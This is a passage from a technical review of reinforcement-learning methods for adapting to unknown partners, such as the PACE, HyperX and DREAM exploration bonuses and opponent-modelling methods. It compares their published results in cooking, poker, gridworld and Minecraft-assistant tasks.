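Even with the bonus, PACE stopped exploring when Ma and colleagues lowered the discount factor in the kitchen from 0.99 to 0.9. At 0.999 it kept visiting the lower room, but training became unstable. Both results are expected if delay matters, because a low factor makes later dishes almost worthless and a high one adds noise. But they don't show that delay caused the failure at 0.99, where a dish served a few dozen steps after the visit keeps most of its value.

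In poker, they varied the length of the runs used in training and then tested each agent on runs of several lengths. The entries are chips per hand:

| Hands in the test | Trained on 20 | Trained on 50 | Trained on 100 | Trained on 150 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.039 | 0.040 | 0.040 | 0.038 |
| 100 | 0.044 | 0.047 | 0.049 | 0.048 |
| 150 | 0.046 | 0.050 | 0.053 | 0.053 |

Over the first 20 hands alone, the agent trained on runs of 20 did best, with 0.029. The agent trained on 150 hands started badly and caught up later. One can work out from the averages that it earned about 0.06 per hand in the last 50 hands of a long run, against about 0.05 for the agent trained on 20. So agents trained for longer runs do seem to accept early losses for later gains, as the value of information predicts. The effect is small, though. Over 150 hands it comes to about one chip, and many neighbouring entries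 differ by less than the spread between training runs. (That spread also accounts for the 0.049 here, where the main comparison gave 0.047 for the same setting.)

### How new were the new partners?

All the kitchen partners follow hand-written rules. Ma and colleagues prefer them to partners that have learned by playing with copies of themselves, because self-play often produces arbitrary habits, such as accepting plates only at one counter.

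The test partners differ from the training partners in how they choose paths and how often they act at random, but they draw on the same nine recipes, so the agent never has to cook a dish it hasn't practised.

One experiment kept the training pool at 18 partners but limited it to two, four or six recipes, and left the test partners unchanged. The last column is calculated from the reported results. It shows how often, to produce those results, the agent would have had to succeed with partners whose recipe it knew, if it always failed with the others and the test partners were spread evenly across recipes.

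| Recipes in the training pool | Success rate with all test partners | Rate needed with familiar recipes |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.193 | 0.87 |
| 4 | 0.392 | 0.88 |
| 6 | 0.486 | 0.73 |
| 9 | 0.553 | 0.55 |

None of these rates is above 1, so the results are compatible with an agent that serves only partners whose recipes are familiar. The agent may have learned to recognise which of several known types it has met, which is useful but narrower than finding out what an arbitrary stranger wants. Predator-prey is a somewhat harder test of this, because the prey in the test follow paths that never occurred in training. PACE also kept its lead there with one more predator and one more prey (−4.35 against −4.82 for LIAMX).

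In a further test, the partner in the kitchen changed without warning after the fifth of ten episodes. PACE succeeded in 43.5% of episodes, Generalist in 12.0% and LIAMX in 11.6%. PACE needed a hand-written rule to detect the change, because it had trained only with partners that never change. The rule cleared the agent's memory whenever its score for an episode fell below a threshold 80% of the way from its worst score so far to its best. The agent then started probing again, as it would with a new partner.

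Ma and colleagues also paired agents with ten people, for 54 runs of five episodes each. PACE succeeded in 50.4% of episodes and LIAMX in 7.4%. PACE had a similar success rate with rule-based partners, so it doesn't depend on partners that take shortest paths. The researchers call this study preliminary. It compared PACE with only one other method, and people who have a recipe in mind and stick to it are much like the partners in the training pool.

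### When the partner's choice is easy to see

Later studies tested PACE in other versions of Overcooked, where it compared much less favorably with simpler methods. In *NestRL*, Biswas, Kalwar and colleagues (2026) built a kitchen with three recipes and generated fixed partners using Ma and colleagues' procedure. Each recipe needs one ingredient from each side of the counter, so the ego agent can tell what a fixed partner is making from what the partner picks up.

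All the methods compared, including Generalist, succeeded about 95% of the time with these partners. This Generalist had the same kind of network and main training settings as the one that scored 0.111 in the nine-recipe kitchen. Having fewer recipes makes the task easier, but this explains only part of the result. With three recipes, an agent that tried one dish after another and stayed with the first that worked would average 80% over five episodes. To reach 95%, it has to work out the right dish from its partner's behaviour during the first episode in most runs. An agent trained on task reward can evidently learn to do this when the evidence is easy to see.

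Biswas and colleagues were mainly interested in partners who adapt as well. They trained a group of adaptive partners against the fixed ones, and then tested each method with adaptive partners it had never met:

| Method | Success after training with fixed partners | Success after training with adaptive partners |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | 56% | 83% |
| Generalist | 53% | 87% |
| LIAM | 50% | 70% |
| LIAMX | 35% | 92% |
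| LILI | 44% | 68% |
| The researchers' own network | 63% | 82% |

The choice of training partners made a large difference here, while PACE's bonus made hardly any. The adaptive partners had learned to wait until the other cook commits to a recipe. Agents trained only with fixed partners often wait too, so the two cooks get stuck. Reading the partner more carefully doesn't help when the partner is waiting to be led. The agent has to learn to choose a recipe first, and agents learned this under every method when they trained with partners who follow.

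Human partners also adapt. In one study, 25 participants each played two rounds of five episodes with each agent. PACE delivered a dish in 52.0% of episodes, and the researchers' own agent did so in 79.6%. Over the five episodes of a round, PACE's rate stayed flat while the other agent's rose. PACE had trained with fixed partners and the other agent with adaptive ones, so the study compares training partners more than it compares bonuses.

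In a larger kitchen with six recipes, each adaptive partner can make only two of them, and the ego agent doesn't know which two. Biswas and colleagues' agent, trained only on the game's own reward, learned to probe for this by picking up an ingredient, holding it and watching the partner. Partners who can use the ingredient respond after a median of 12 steps, compared with 29 for the others. The agent succeeded in 77% of episodes, compared with 28% to 41% for the methods that had trained with fixed partners.

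The probe may have contributed little to that figure. The agent's first ingredient already suited the partner in 87% of episodes, presumably in part because the agent remembered earlier episodes with the same partner. In the remaining 13%, it switched to a suitable ingredient 61% of the time and then succeeded in 21% of those cases, or less than 2% of all episodes. The probe could still matter more if the agent mostly uses it in the first episode and benefits in later ones. The game also gives half a point for picking up a new object, so this probe is rewarded immediately, unlike a walk to another room.

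Two more studies found no advantage for PACE. *CooT* (Wang, Chuang and colleagues, 2025) adapted PACE to five ordinary Overcooked layouts, where no wall blocks the agent's view. The partners were trained networks with various hidden preferences, such as an aversion to picking up dishes. Over 50 episodes with each partner, PACE averaged a return of 36, while a recurrent network trained on a varied population without an identification bonus averaged 56. The paper's own method, a transformer that learns by imitating best responses to many partners, reached 69.

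PACE hardly improved over the 50 episodes. Wang and colleagues suspect that training the policy, the memory and the classifier together is unstable, and that matching a stranger to one of the training partners misleads the agent when the stranger resembles none of them. The second explanation is consistent with the experiment on fewer recipes. A bonus for revealing the partner also adds little if the agent can already see the partner.

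*CooT* gives PACE many episodes to adapt, but *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) gives it only one. In that single episode, PACE scored about the same as a simple best response to the training population. The paper attributes this to PACE's design, which suits adaptation between episodes and identifies a partner too slowly to help within one episode.

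These studies show that PACE's advantage doesn't carry over to games where the partner is easy to observe or waits for the agent to lead. None of them used the two-room kitchen with nine recipes, so they neither confirm nor refute the result that supported the bonus. That result still rests on three training runs per method by the researchers who invented the bonus.

### An assistant that stopped building

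An agent trained on task reward can fail to adapt for reasons other than a failure to probe. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) trained an assistant to help a builder, a program that imitates human players, construct houses in a simplified version of Minecraft. Only the builder knows which of more than $10^{400}$ possible houses they should build. They share a reward, gaining a point whenever either of them correctly places or removes a block and losing a point for each mistake. An episode lasts up to 1,500 steps.

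The researchers first trained the assistant with the standard algorithm PPO and a recurrent network. They then made several cumulative changes, one at a time, and finally tried their own method, AssistanceZero.

| Assistant | Share of the house finished | Blocks placed or broken by the builder | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70.8% | 200 | none |
| PPO with a recurrent network | 71.6% | 203 | 0.0% |
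| PPO without memory | 72.4% | 200 | 2.2% |
| The same, rewarded only for its own actions | 74.0% | 200 | 3.5% |
| The same, with extra training on block types | 74.1% | 191 | 7.2% |
| AssistanceZero | 79.8% | 158 | 27.0% |

The recurrent PPO assistant did not help the builder at all. Laidlaw and colleagues attribute this to a noisy training signal. The assistant's reward depends partly on the builder's actions, and even a sensible guess about an unknown house sometimes turns out wrong. Early in training, the clearest pattern in the rewards is that placing or breaking blocks tends to lose points, so the assistant learns to build little or nothing.

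A credit assignment problem is a much more likely explanation for the PPO assistant's trouble than a lack of probing. The assistant could probe by, for instance, placing a block to see whether the builder removes it, but it can get useful information without doing so. It sees every block in the world and who last changed it, so it can learn about the house by standing still and watching the builder work. The PPO assistant had this information and didn't use it.

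The noise that the builder's actions add to the reward seems to be only a small part of that problem. When the researchers removed it by rewarding the assistant only for its own actions, the assistant's share rose from 2.2% to 3.5%. (This change also alters the goal, since such an assistant could gain by keeping the builder from working.) The larger cause may be the same circular dependence that discourages probing. An untrained assistant mostly places the wrong blocks, so training makes it build less before it has learned to infer the house. An assistant that doesn't build then gets no reward for inferring anything.

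AssistanceZero avoids this problem by training prediction separately. One part of its network learns to predict the finished house and another the builder's next action. Both can learn from the builder's actions even while the assistant does nothing. A search procedure then uses these predictions to estimate which actions will earn reward, and the policy learns to copy the search. Adding a similar prediction task to PPO without the search didn't help, and in the best PPO version it lowered the assistant's share from 7.2% to 2.8%.

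The discount factor can't explain the difference, since it was 0.95 for both methods. Even with search switched off after training, AssistanceZero's policy built 27.3% of the house, so a network of this kind can represent a helpful assistant, but PPO training didn't produce one.

The researchers then retrained AssistanceZero with a more realistic simulated builder and tested it with 16 people. Participants needed significantly fewer block actions than when they built alone, and rated the assistant's helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 4.0 for an expert human helper. Several were impressed by how it responded to corrections. After someone removed one or two wrong blocks, the assistant often removed the others itself. It had learned to use the evidence it got when people corrected its mistakes, although nothing in its training rewarded it for gathering evidence.

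## Would a better model of the co-player be enough?

A better model of the co-player can help an agent adapt, but it is not always enough. AssistanceZero learned to predict the builder even while it was doing nothing itself, and those predictions later made it useful. In Ma and colleagues' kitchen, however, four methods that modelled the co-player or its effects did no better than a plain recurrent network.

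If everything the left-hand cook sees from the upper room is equally likely whichever recipe its partner prefers, Bayes' rule leaves its belief at 1/9 for each recipe, however long it watches. That belief is correct given what the cook has seen, so no model could improve on it. The real upper room does reveal a little, because the partner ignores dishes it doesn't want. Still, a model can only turn observations into beliefs, and the agent's own policy largely determines which observations it gets.

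### What the models predict and what they assume

Papoudakis, Christianos and Albrecht (2020), in *Agent Modelling under Partial Observability for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, introduced LIAM, which trains a recurrent network to compress the ego agent's own observations and actions into a vector $z_t$. A second network tries to reconstruct the co-player's side of the game from that vector. Together they minimise

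$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{t=1}^{H}\left[\,\lVert \hat{o}(z_t) - o^{\text{co}}_t \rVert^2 - \log \hat{\pi}(a^{\text{co}}_t \mid z_t)\right]$$

where $H$ is the length of the episode, $o^{\text{co}}_t$ and $a^{\text{co}}_t$ are what the co-player sees and does, and $\hat{o}$ and $\hat{\pi}$ are the network's predictions of them. The training program can look up the true values. After training, the agent keeps only the first network and acts on $z_t$ and its current observation.

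Papoudakis and colleagues warn that the model will learn only an average over the possible co-players unless the co-player's actions affect what the ego agent observes. A cook who never leaves the upper room observes no such effects, so its model would learn only that average.

*Learning Latent Representations to Influence Multi-Agent Interaction* (Xie, Losey and colleagues, 2020) presents LILI, a method for co-players that change strategy from one episode to the next. LILI learns to predict the co-player's next strategy from the last episode, and uses that prediction to forecast states and rewards. Its policy maximises discounted reward over many episodes, so it can learn to steer the co-player. In air hockey, for example, the opponent aims away from where the agent last blocked, so the agent learns to block in places that draw the next shot to where it defends best.

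LILI assumes that the partner's strategy stays fixed within an episode and that the last episode usually reveals enough to infer it. A cook that discovered its partner's recipe in episode one could use it in episode two, but could use it in episode three only if episode two had revealed it again. LILI also assumes that all partners change strategy by the same rule. *RILI* (2022) drops this assumption by using a longer history of interactions.

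MeLIBA learns a belief about each co-player in two parts, one for its permanent character and one for a state of mind that can change at every step. Zintgraf and colleagues train this belief to predict the co-player's future actions. The policy receives the belief's mean and variance, so it can act differently when the belief is uncertain. MeLIBA assumes that the agent sees the full state and all the other players' actions, which rules out a hidden lower room.

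*Greedy when Sure and Conservative when Uncertain about the Opponents* (Fu, Tian and colleagues, 2022) describes GSCU. Before play, GSCU learns a compact representation of opponent policies and a single policy that responds to any of them. During play, it updates a belief about the current opponent, and a bandit algorithm chooses between the response to that belief and a fixed cautious policy. Fu and colleagues prove a better guarantee for this combination than for always using either policy. Caution limits the agent's losses while it is uncertain, but doesn't necessarily reduce the uncertainty. If the cautious policy reveals little about the opponent, the agent can stay cautious for the whole run.

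LILI and MeLIBA both maximise long-run reward, so a worthwhile probe would raise their scores. But neither has a mechanism that makes the agent try the probe often enough in training to discover this.

### Games that give the evidence away

In one of LIAM's test games, two agents must each walk to the landmark of their own colour, but each can see only the other's colour. They send each other messages, and both lose reward at every step in proportion to their distance from the right landmarks. In one episode, the ego agent sent several different messages and watched how its co-player reacted. At step 7 it was heading for the wrong landmark, but a few steps later it had worked out its colour and turned round.

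The messages worked as probes without an exploration bonus. But sending them carried no penalty, and the agent received feedback on its position at every step. The training algorithm also included a small reward for random actions, so the messages might have varied even if the agent had never learned to use them as probes.

The agent gave up just as little reward to learn about its opponent in one of MeLIBA's tests, the Game of Chicken. Two drivers head towards each other. If both swerve, each gets 1, and if neither does, each loses 1. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0 and the other gets 8. Each opponent swerves only after the agent has swerved one, two or three times in a row, depending on its type. The best strategy is to keep swerving until the opponent does too, which reveals its type. From then on, the agent swerves just enough times in a row to make the opponent swerve next, and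 then drives straight.

This strategy earns 49, 33 or 25 points over a 13-round game, depending on which of the three types the co-player is. An agent that knew the type from the start could not earn more, so an agent loses no points by finding it out during play. Both MeLIBA and the model-free RL² learned the strategy quickly.

A better model did help in another of MeLIBA's games, in which two agents carry coloured coins to matching banks. Some partners collect only one colour and others alternate, so the ego agent does best by concentrating on the coins its partner will leave. It sees the whole grid and can watch its partner. Averaged over three training runs, MeLIBA scored 10.1, RL² 7.7 and a policy that couldn't adapt 1.3. RL²'s memory held some information about the partner's type, but less than MeLIBA's did. MeLIBA's advantage came from making better use of what both agents could see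 their partners doing.

### An agent with a perfect belief

While developing HyperX, Zintgraf and colleagues tested what happens when the model is perfect but the agent has to act to get evidence. They used HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged robot that runs along a line. It should run forward in half of the tasks and backward in the other half. It gets reward for speed in the correct direction only when it is more than 5 units from its starting point. It has 200 steps and gets a small penalty for using its motors. The best strategy is to run far enough one way to see whether the reward is positive, and to turn round if it isn't.

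The exact belief is easy to compute here. It is 50:50 until the robot receives a reward outside the interval, and then the robot is certain. The researchers gave this belief to one agent and trained it with ordinary reinforcement learning. Other agents had to learn their beliefs with VariBAD, the method HyperX builds on.

| Belief | Bonus during training | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | None | −3.0 |
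| Exact | For new beliefs | −3.6 |
| Exact | For new states | 639 |
| Exact | For new hyper-states | 824 |
| Learned | None | −1.1 |
| Learned | For prediction errors | −0.7 |
| Learned | For new hyper-states | 462 |
| Learned | For both (HyperX) | 820 |

Without a bonus, the agent with the exact belief did no better than the one that had to learn its belief. Neither learned to go far enough to discover its task. As long as the robot stayed near the start, the correct belief was 50:50, so even a perfect model would have stayed at 50:50.

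This result shows that a perfect belief isn't always enough, but it doesn't isolate the problem of gathering information. The robot finds the reward and the information in the same place, so if it never gets there, it misses both. Even a robot that knew the correct direction from the beginning might have had trouble finding the first reward. A cleaner test would be to give the robot that knowledge and check whether it still stayed near its starting point.

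The difference between 639 and 824 relates more specifically to information. With a bonus for new states, the robot learned to leave the interval. If it had gone the wrong way, it often came back and stopped in the region without reward. It had already visited the places on the other side many times, so they no longer earned much of a bonus. With a bonus for new hyper-states, those places count as new once the robot's belief has changed, because it has seldom been there knowing it should run that way.

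### How HyperX combines two bonuses

HyperX measures the novelty of a hyper-state $s^+$ by how badly one network imitates another:

$$r^{\text{hyper}}(s^+) = \lVert f(s^+) - g(s^+) \rVert^2$$

The network $g$ has fixed random weights. The network $f$ learns to copy $g$'s output on the hyper-states the agent visits, so the copy is accurate for familiar hyper-states and poor for new ones.

The other bonus is the error of the belief model:

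$$r^{\text{error}}_t = -\,\mathbb{E}_{m \sim b_t}\left[\log p(r_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, s_t, m) + \log p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1}, m)\right]$$

Here $m$ is a task description sampled from the current belief $b_t$, and $p$ is the probability that the model gives to the reward and state the agent has just observed. Because $b_t$ already takes this observation into account, a large error usually means that the model hasn't yet learned to use what the agent sees, and the bonus shrinks as the model learns.

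Training maximises the task reward plus $\lambda_h r^{\text{hyper}} + \lambda_e r^{\text{error}}$. The weights $\lambda_h$ and $\lambda_e$ fall during training, so the final agent pursues only the task reward.

The hyper-state bonus was enough when the agent had exact beliefs, but with learned beliefs the agent reached only 462. Early in training, a learned belief contains almost no information about the task, so it may hardly change when the robot leaves the interval. The agent then gets its novelty bonus for hyper-states that don't distinguish the two tasks, and the bonus can run out before the beliefs become useful.

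With the error bonus alone, the robot scored −0.7. Zintgraf and colleagues don't explain this result in detail, but they saw something similar with MetaCURE, another method, whose bonus rewards information about the task. The robot went to the edge of the interval, had no reason to go further, and scored −0.3. Adding the hyper-state bonus to the error bonus raised the score to 811. The robot needs a reason to go where it can learn about the task, and then to try different ways of using what it has learned.

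Better training for the belief model can replace the error bonus, but not the hyper-state bonus. The researchers tried a method whose belief network learns from the correct task labels. It scored 840 with the hyper-state bonus alone, but without any bonus the robot didn't explore and the score was −0.1.

### A mountain and three rooms

Treasure Mountain separates information from reward better than the robot task does, because an agent can find the treasure without looking for information. This is the earlier example of a treasure hidden in tall grass, with the treasure somewhere on a circle around the mountain. The agent has 100 steps. It gets 10 points for each step at the treasure and loses about 5 for each step elsewhere, or up to 5.5 on the mountain.

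By a rough calculation, an agent takes about 28 steps on average to reach the treasure by walking round the circle, and about 17 by way of the top. The higher penalty on the mountain takes away only about 2 points in total, while arriving 11 steps sooner gains about 165. But an agent that can't yet use the view still has to search the circle after it comes down, so the climb wastes about 17 steps and loses it about 250 points. The wasted time therefore discourages an untrained agent much more than the climbing penalty does.

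VariBAD, RL² and the method trained on correct labels learned to walk round the circle in all ten training runs. HyperX learned to climb first in all ten. The agent learned to climb first in seven runs with only the error bonus, and in none with only the hyper-state bonus.

After HyperX discovered the top, where prediction errors were large, it stayed there for a while and its score fell. The bonus kept it climbing through that stage, and its score improved later when it learned to look and then go straight to the treasure. In the five-episode game, an agent's returns may also have to fall while it learns to respond to what a probe reveals.

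The three-room gridworld shows how a bonus for new states can be insufficient. The agent starts in the middle room, where a hidden goal gives 1 point per step. Reaching it unlocks a goal worth 10 points per step in one of the outer rooms, and reaching that goal unlocks one worth 100 per step in the middle room. The agent sees only its own position, not which goals are available. An episode lasts 50 steps, so one step at the last goal earns more than a whole episode at the first.

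VariBAD stayed at the goal worth 1. With a bonus for new states, it went on to the goal worth 10 and stayed there because it had already explored the middle room thoroughly. HyperX went back and found the goal worth 100, because finding the second goal had changed its belief and so made the middle room count as new again. Each result is based on three training runs.

None of these tasks has a co-player. The researchers also directed the robot's exploration by computing its novelty bonus only from the belief and the robot's position along the line, leaving out everything else about its body. In a kitchen, no single number captures where an agent should explore. The bonus also depended on its settings, and the robot's score fell to 533 when the researchers made the random network's initial weights one and a half times as large.

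Many standard benchmarks need no such bonus. In two tasks where a simulated robot arm must reach a point or push an object, VariBAD succeeded every time without one, even when the only reward was for success. In a harder pick-and-place task with frequent rewards, HyperX succeeded in 9 of 20 training runs, compared with 6 for VariBAD. When the only reward was for success, each method learned something in just one run out of 20. HyperX also failed in Norman and Clune's treasure rooms, where exploring meant giving up much more reward.

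### When opponent modelling pays

Recent studies clarify what a model of the co-player can do when ordinary play supplies the evidence. In *When Does Opponent Modeling Pay Off?*, Petran and Edelkamp (2027) trained agents to compete for food on a fog-covered grid, using a model that estimates where the opponent is heading. The agent gets no reward for watching its opponent, but the two often meet because they want the same food.

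On a map with seven scattered pieces of food, the agent with the model collected 3.33 pieces per game in thick fog, against 2.69 for an agent without it. Blanking out the model's predictions after training lowered the score to 2.23 in thick fog, and from 3.50 to 3.02 in thinner fog. The agent evidently relied on the predictions more when it could see less, although blanking them also gave the network an input that never appeared in training.

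The model helped little on a map with plenty of food when training went well. It also gave no clear advantage against an opponent that tried to reach the food nearest the learner before the learner did, because that opponent's goal depended on the learner's position, which the learner already knew. In harder training conditions, the model prevented failures that ruined some runs of the plain agent. Much of that benefit remained when the researchers blanked out the model's predictions, so that part didn't depend on knowing the opponent's destination during play.

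Petran and Edelkamp also ran into a version of the chicken-and-egg problem. If the model and the policy both started untrained, the early predictions were noise, so the policy learned to ignore them and rarely recovered. They solved this by first training the model on games between hand-written players. That works if those games contain the evidence the agent will see later, but it wouldn't lead a cook to enter the lower room.

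In *Generalized Intention Modeling in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Odrowaz-Sypniewski, Bayrooti and colleagues (2026) found that what a model of an opponent should predict depends on the game. Their method, MIX, combines four predictions: the opponent's actions, its observations, the future state of the game and the agent's own future reward. They tested it in Kuhn poker, predator-prey, a food-collecting game and football. Each prediction did badly on its own in at least one game, while the combination matched or beat nearly all the alternatives. Its lead was largest when the opponents differed most from one another.

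The evidence again came from ordinary play. In the three games where the researchers checked, a simple classifier could identify the opponent from MIX's internal representation far more often than by chance. They didn't test whether the agent could have learned more by playing differently. Their comparison agent had neither a model nor memory, so some of MIX's lead over it may come from memory alone.

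Ribeiro, Oren and colleagues (2025), in *RecBayes*, built an agent that joins a team it has trained with before, without being told which team it is or how the team divides the work. A classifier estimates the probability $p_t(k)$ of each known combination of team and task from what the agent sees in a small area around itself. The agent then mixes the policies it learned for each combination:

$$\pi_t(a) = \sum_k p_t(k)\,\pi^k(a)$$

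This formula cannot produce a deliberate probe, because each $\pi^k$ is a good response to a team the agent already knows, and an agent that knows its team has no reason to investigate it. A cook built this way would mix nine policies, none of which visits the lower room just to see what the partner likes. In the five-episode game, it would pick one of the four tailored responses at random and earn 1.25, less than the 2 it could get from ordinary play.

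RecBayes nevertheless did well in two grid games, because an agent that works alongside a team sees how its teammates move. Ribeiro and colleagues rate it near-optimal in 10 of 12 settings with one learning algorithm and in 11 with another. But high scores are easy to get on their scale, which gives 1 to an original team member and 0 to an agent that moves at random, because random agents took hundreds of steps. In one setting rated near-optimal, with a score of 0.95, RecBayes took 21 steps on average, while an agent that knew the team and task took 11. In the worst setting, RecBayes took 79 steps and the informed agent took 18. Some of that gap might arise because RecBayes never looked for certain evidence, but a slow classifier or a poor mix of policies could also explain it.

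### Separating a poor model from missing evidence

Comparing an agent with two others can show what it lacks. One is given the exact belief about the co-player's type that follows from its own observations, as in the robot test, and the other is told the type from the start. If the exact belief raises the score, the original agent needed a better model of the co-player. If the score rises only when the type is given, the original agent isn't getting the evidence it needs to infer the type.

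In the five-episode game, an agent that never probes earns 2. It still earns 2 when given the exact belief about the co-player's type, because it never sees anything that would change that belief. An agent that probes earns 4, and one that already knows the type earns 5, so the payoff from knowing the type overstates what an agent could gain by probing to find it out.

Papoudakis and colleagues made part of this comparison for LIAM by including an agent that could see the co-player's observations and actions throughout the game. In all three of their games, LIAM scored closer to that agent than to a recurrent network with no model of the co-player. Better modelling closed most of the gap between the recurrent network and the agent with full information, which left little for probing to add.

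The kitchen would suit the full comparison because its partners follow known rules, so one can calculate, or at least approximate, the exact belief. A cook with that belief could rule out a recipe each time its partner ignored a dish. If it made one dish per episode and learned nothing else from the upper room, it could do no better than trial and error, which falls well short of PACE's success rate.

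## What can an agent be rewarded for so that it learns to probe?

HyperX's bonuses made agents explore by rewarding them for reaching unfamiliar hyper-states and situations where predictions were poor. A designer can also reward the agent more directly for finding out what it needs to know. In the five-episode game, training discourages probing until $q$, the probability of responding correctly after a probe, reaches 1/2. The agent therefore needs either a reason to probe before it can use what a probe reveals, or a way to practise its responses without probing first.

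### Rewarding the agent for knowing its co-player

PACE's bonus gives the agent a reason to probe. Ma and colleagues derive it from the mutual information between the co-player $\psi$ and the context $C$, which measures how much the context reduces uncertainty about the co-player:

$$I(\psi; C) = H(\psi) - H(\psi \mid C) = H(\psi) + \mathbb{E}\left[\log P(\psi \mid C)\right]$$

Here $H$ is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. $H(\psi)$ depends only on the training pool, and for 18 equally likely partners it is $\ln 18 \approx 2.89$. The agent can influence only the last term, which increases with the actual partner's probability given the context.

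Nobody can calculate that probability exactly, so a classifier estimates it. The classifier takes the same summary of the context as the policy and outputs a probability for each member of the pool. The training program chooses which partner to put in the kitchen, so it can correct the classifier after each estimate. The classifier always learns from games the current agent has just played.

The agent's reward during training is then

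$$\tilde{r}_t = r_t + c\, h(\psi \mid C_t)$$

where $r_t$ is the task reward, $h(\psi \mid C_t)$ is the probability that the classifier gives to the true co-player, and $c$ sets the size of the bonus. (With several co-players, the bonus is the average of these probabilities.) Ma and colleagues use the probability instead of its logarithm because it always lies between 0 and 1. A logarithm has no lower limit, so a single confident mistake could outweigh everything else.

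This substitution slightly changes what the agent earns the bonus for. Suppose one way of playing always narrows the 18 partners down to two, while another identifies the partner for certain in 60% of runs and reveals nothing in the rest. The second earns the larger bonus, because the average probability assigned to the true partner is 0.62, compared with 0.50 for the first. Mutual information is higher for the first, because it depends on the average logarithm of that probability, which is −0.69 for the first and −1.16 for the second.

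In the kitchen, $c$ starts at 0.2. If the classifier assigns equal probability to all 18 partners, the agent collects a bonus of about 1.1 over 100 steps. If the classifier assigns 90% probability to the correct partner, the agent collects 18. A finished dish is worth 10, so early in training the agent can gain more by identifying its partner than by completing a dish.

To see what this does to the local optimum, suppose that at the end of each episode in the five-episode game, the agent gets $c$ times the probability of the true type. Without a probe this probability stays at 1/4, and after a probe it is 1, so probing adds $5c - 5c/4 = 3.75c$ over the run. The slope of the return in $p$, the probability of probing, becomes

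$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial p} = 4q - 2 + 3.75c$$

For an untrained agent, with $q$ at 1/4, training now makes probing more common if $c$ is above about 0.27. Once $q$ reaches 0.4, a $c$ of 0.11 is enough, and once $q$ passes 1/2, the agent needs no bonus. A designer can therefore reduce the bonus as the agent's responses improve. If the designer reduces it too early, training discourages probing again.

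Ma and colleagues reduce $c$ linearly to zero. In the kitchen, this takes the first 25 million of 30 million training steps. In poker, $c$ starts at 0.01 and reaches zero after 4 million of 5 million steps. In the predator-prey game, it starts at 0.1 and reaches zero only when training ends, so that agent never trains on task reward alone. The schedule does not depend on how well the agent has learned to respond. Ma and colleagues chose the starting values to put the bonus on roughly the same scale as the task reward.

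The bonus for looking breaks one link in the circular dependence between probing and responding. It can grow before the agent knows how to cook for anyone, because the classifier learns as much from a run where the cook sees a carrot and makes the wrong dish as from a run where it makes the right dish. The other link remains, because the agent still practises its responses only after it has probed.

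The bonus also arrives sooner than the reward for the dish. It rises as soon as the agent sees something revealing and stays high afterwards. How much this helps depends on the discount factor, which may explain why PACE stopped exploring at a factor of 0.9 even with its bonus. Going from an even guess to 90% certainty adds about 0.17 to the reward at each later step. At the moment of discovery, these additions total up to 17 points with a factor of 0.99, but only 1.7 with a factor of 0.9. If the walk to the lower room takes ten steps, they are worth about 15 points when the cook sets out with a factor of 0.99, and 0.6 with a factor of 0.9. The cook can earn about 0.6 points by handling one new object in the room where it already is.

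Informative observations can still be rare, and the classifier can't improve its guess until the agent has seen one. PACE does ensure that the agent meets every co-player in the pool, by running one copy of the game for each. Each copy has its own context, which the program clears after the last episode of the run. For the first million steps in the kitchen game, only the classifier and the network that summarises the context learn, presumably so that the bonus is already somewhat informative when the policy starts to learn.

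The method can work badly if the classifier is poor. When Ma and colleagues replaced their simple averaging network with a transformer, the classifier improved quickly at first and then got worse, and the agent succeeded much less often. They suspect the transformer overfit to the latest batch of games.

### Rewarding the agent for finding out

PACE's agent keeps earning a bonus for what it already knows, whereas DREAM (Liu et al.) rewards each increase in the agent's knowledge. DREAM gives this reward to a separate exploration policy that receives no task reward.

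DREAM first works out which information is useful. During training, every problem has a label $\mu$, which for a co-player would be its number in the pool. An encoder turns the label into a code $z$, and an exploitation policy learns to act on this code. Together they maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\left[V(z;\mu)\right] - \lambda\, I(z;\mu)$$

where $V$ is the return that the exploitation policy earns. The second term is the information bottleneck, a penalty for any information about the label that the code contains. The code keeps a distinction only if it raises the return by enough to make up for the penalty. Suppose two partners want the same dish and differ only in how they walk around the kitchen. A cook can treat them alike, so their codes can merge. PACE's classifier tries to tell them apart. If it knows the recipe but can't distinguish the two, it gives the true partner a probability of 1/2,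 and the agent gets half the maximum bonus.

A decoder learns to guess the code from what the exploration policy has seen so far, written $\tau_t$. The exploration policy's reward at each step is the increase in the log probability of the correct code, less a small penalty $\delta$ for taking time:

$$r^{\text{exp}}_t = \log \hat{p}(z \mid \tau_{t+1}) - \log \hat{p}(z \mid \tau_t) - \delta$$

In practice, codes are lists of numbers, and the reward is the reduction in squared distance between the decoder's guess and the true code. When one adds up the reward over an episode of $T$ steps, all the intermediate terms cancel:

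$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r^{\text{exp}}_t = \log \hat{p}(z \mid \tau_T) - \log \hat{p}(z \mid \tau_0) - \delta T$$

An agent that becomes certain, then doubtful and then certain again therefore earns no more than one that became certain once.

If the code distinguishes all 18 partners, both methods measure the same knowledge. DREAM's exploration policy then earns a total of $\ln(0.9 \times 18) \approx 2.8$ for going from an even guess to 90% certainty, whereas PACE keeps giving reward. The table leaves out discounting and the time penalty.

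| What happens over 100 steps | PACE's bonus, with $c = 0.2$ | DREAM's reward |
|---|---|---|
| The agent learns nothing | 1.1 | 0 |
| It becomes 90% certain at step 80 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| It becomes 90% certain at step 20 | 14.6 | 2.8 |
| It was already 90% certain from an earlier episode | 18 | 0 |
| It narrows the pool to two partners at step 10 | 9.1 | 2.2 |
| It becomes fully certain at step 60 | 8.7 | 2.9 |

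The sizes of the two rewards can't be compared directly, because PACE's bonus competes with task reward and DREAM's doesn't. PACE's agent earns far more by finding the answer early. Discounting and the time penalty give DREAM's agent a weaker reason to hurry. In the last two rows, PACE's bonus is slightly higher for finding half the answer quickly than for finding all of it slowly, while DREAM's reward is higher for the full answer.

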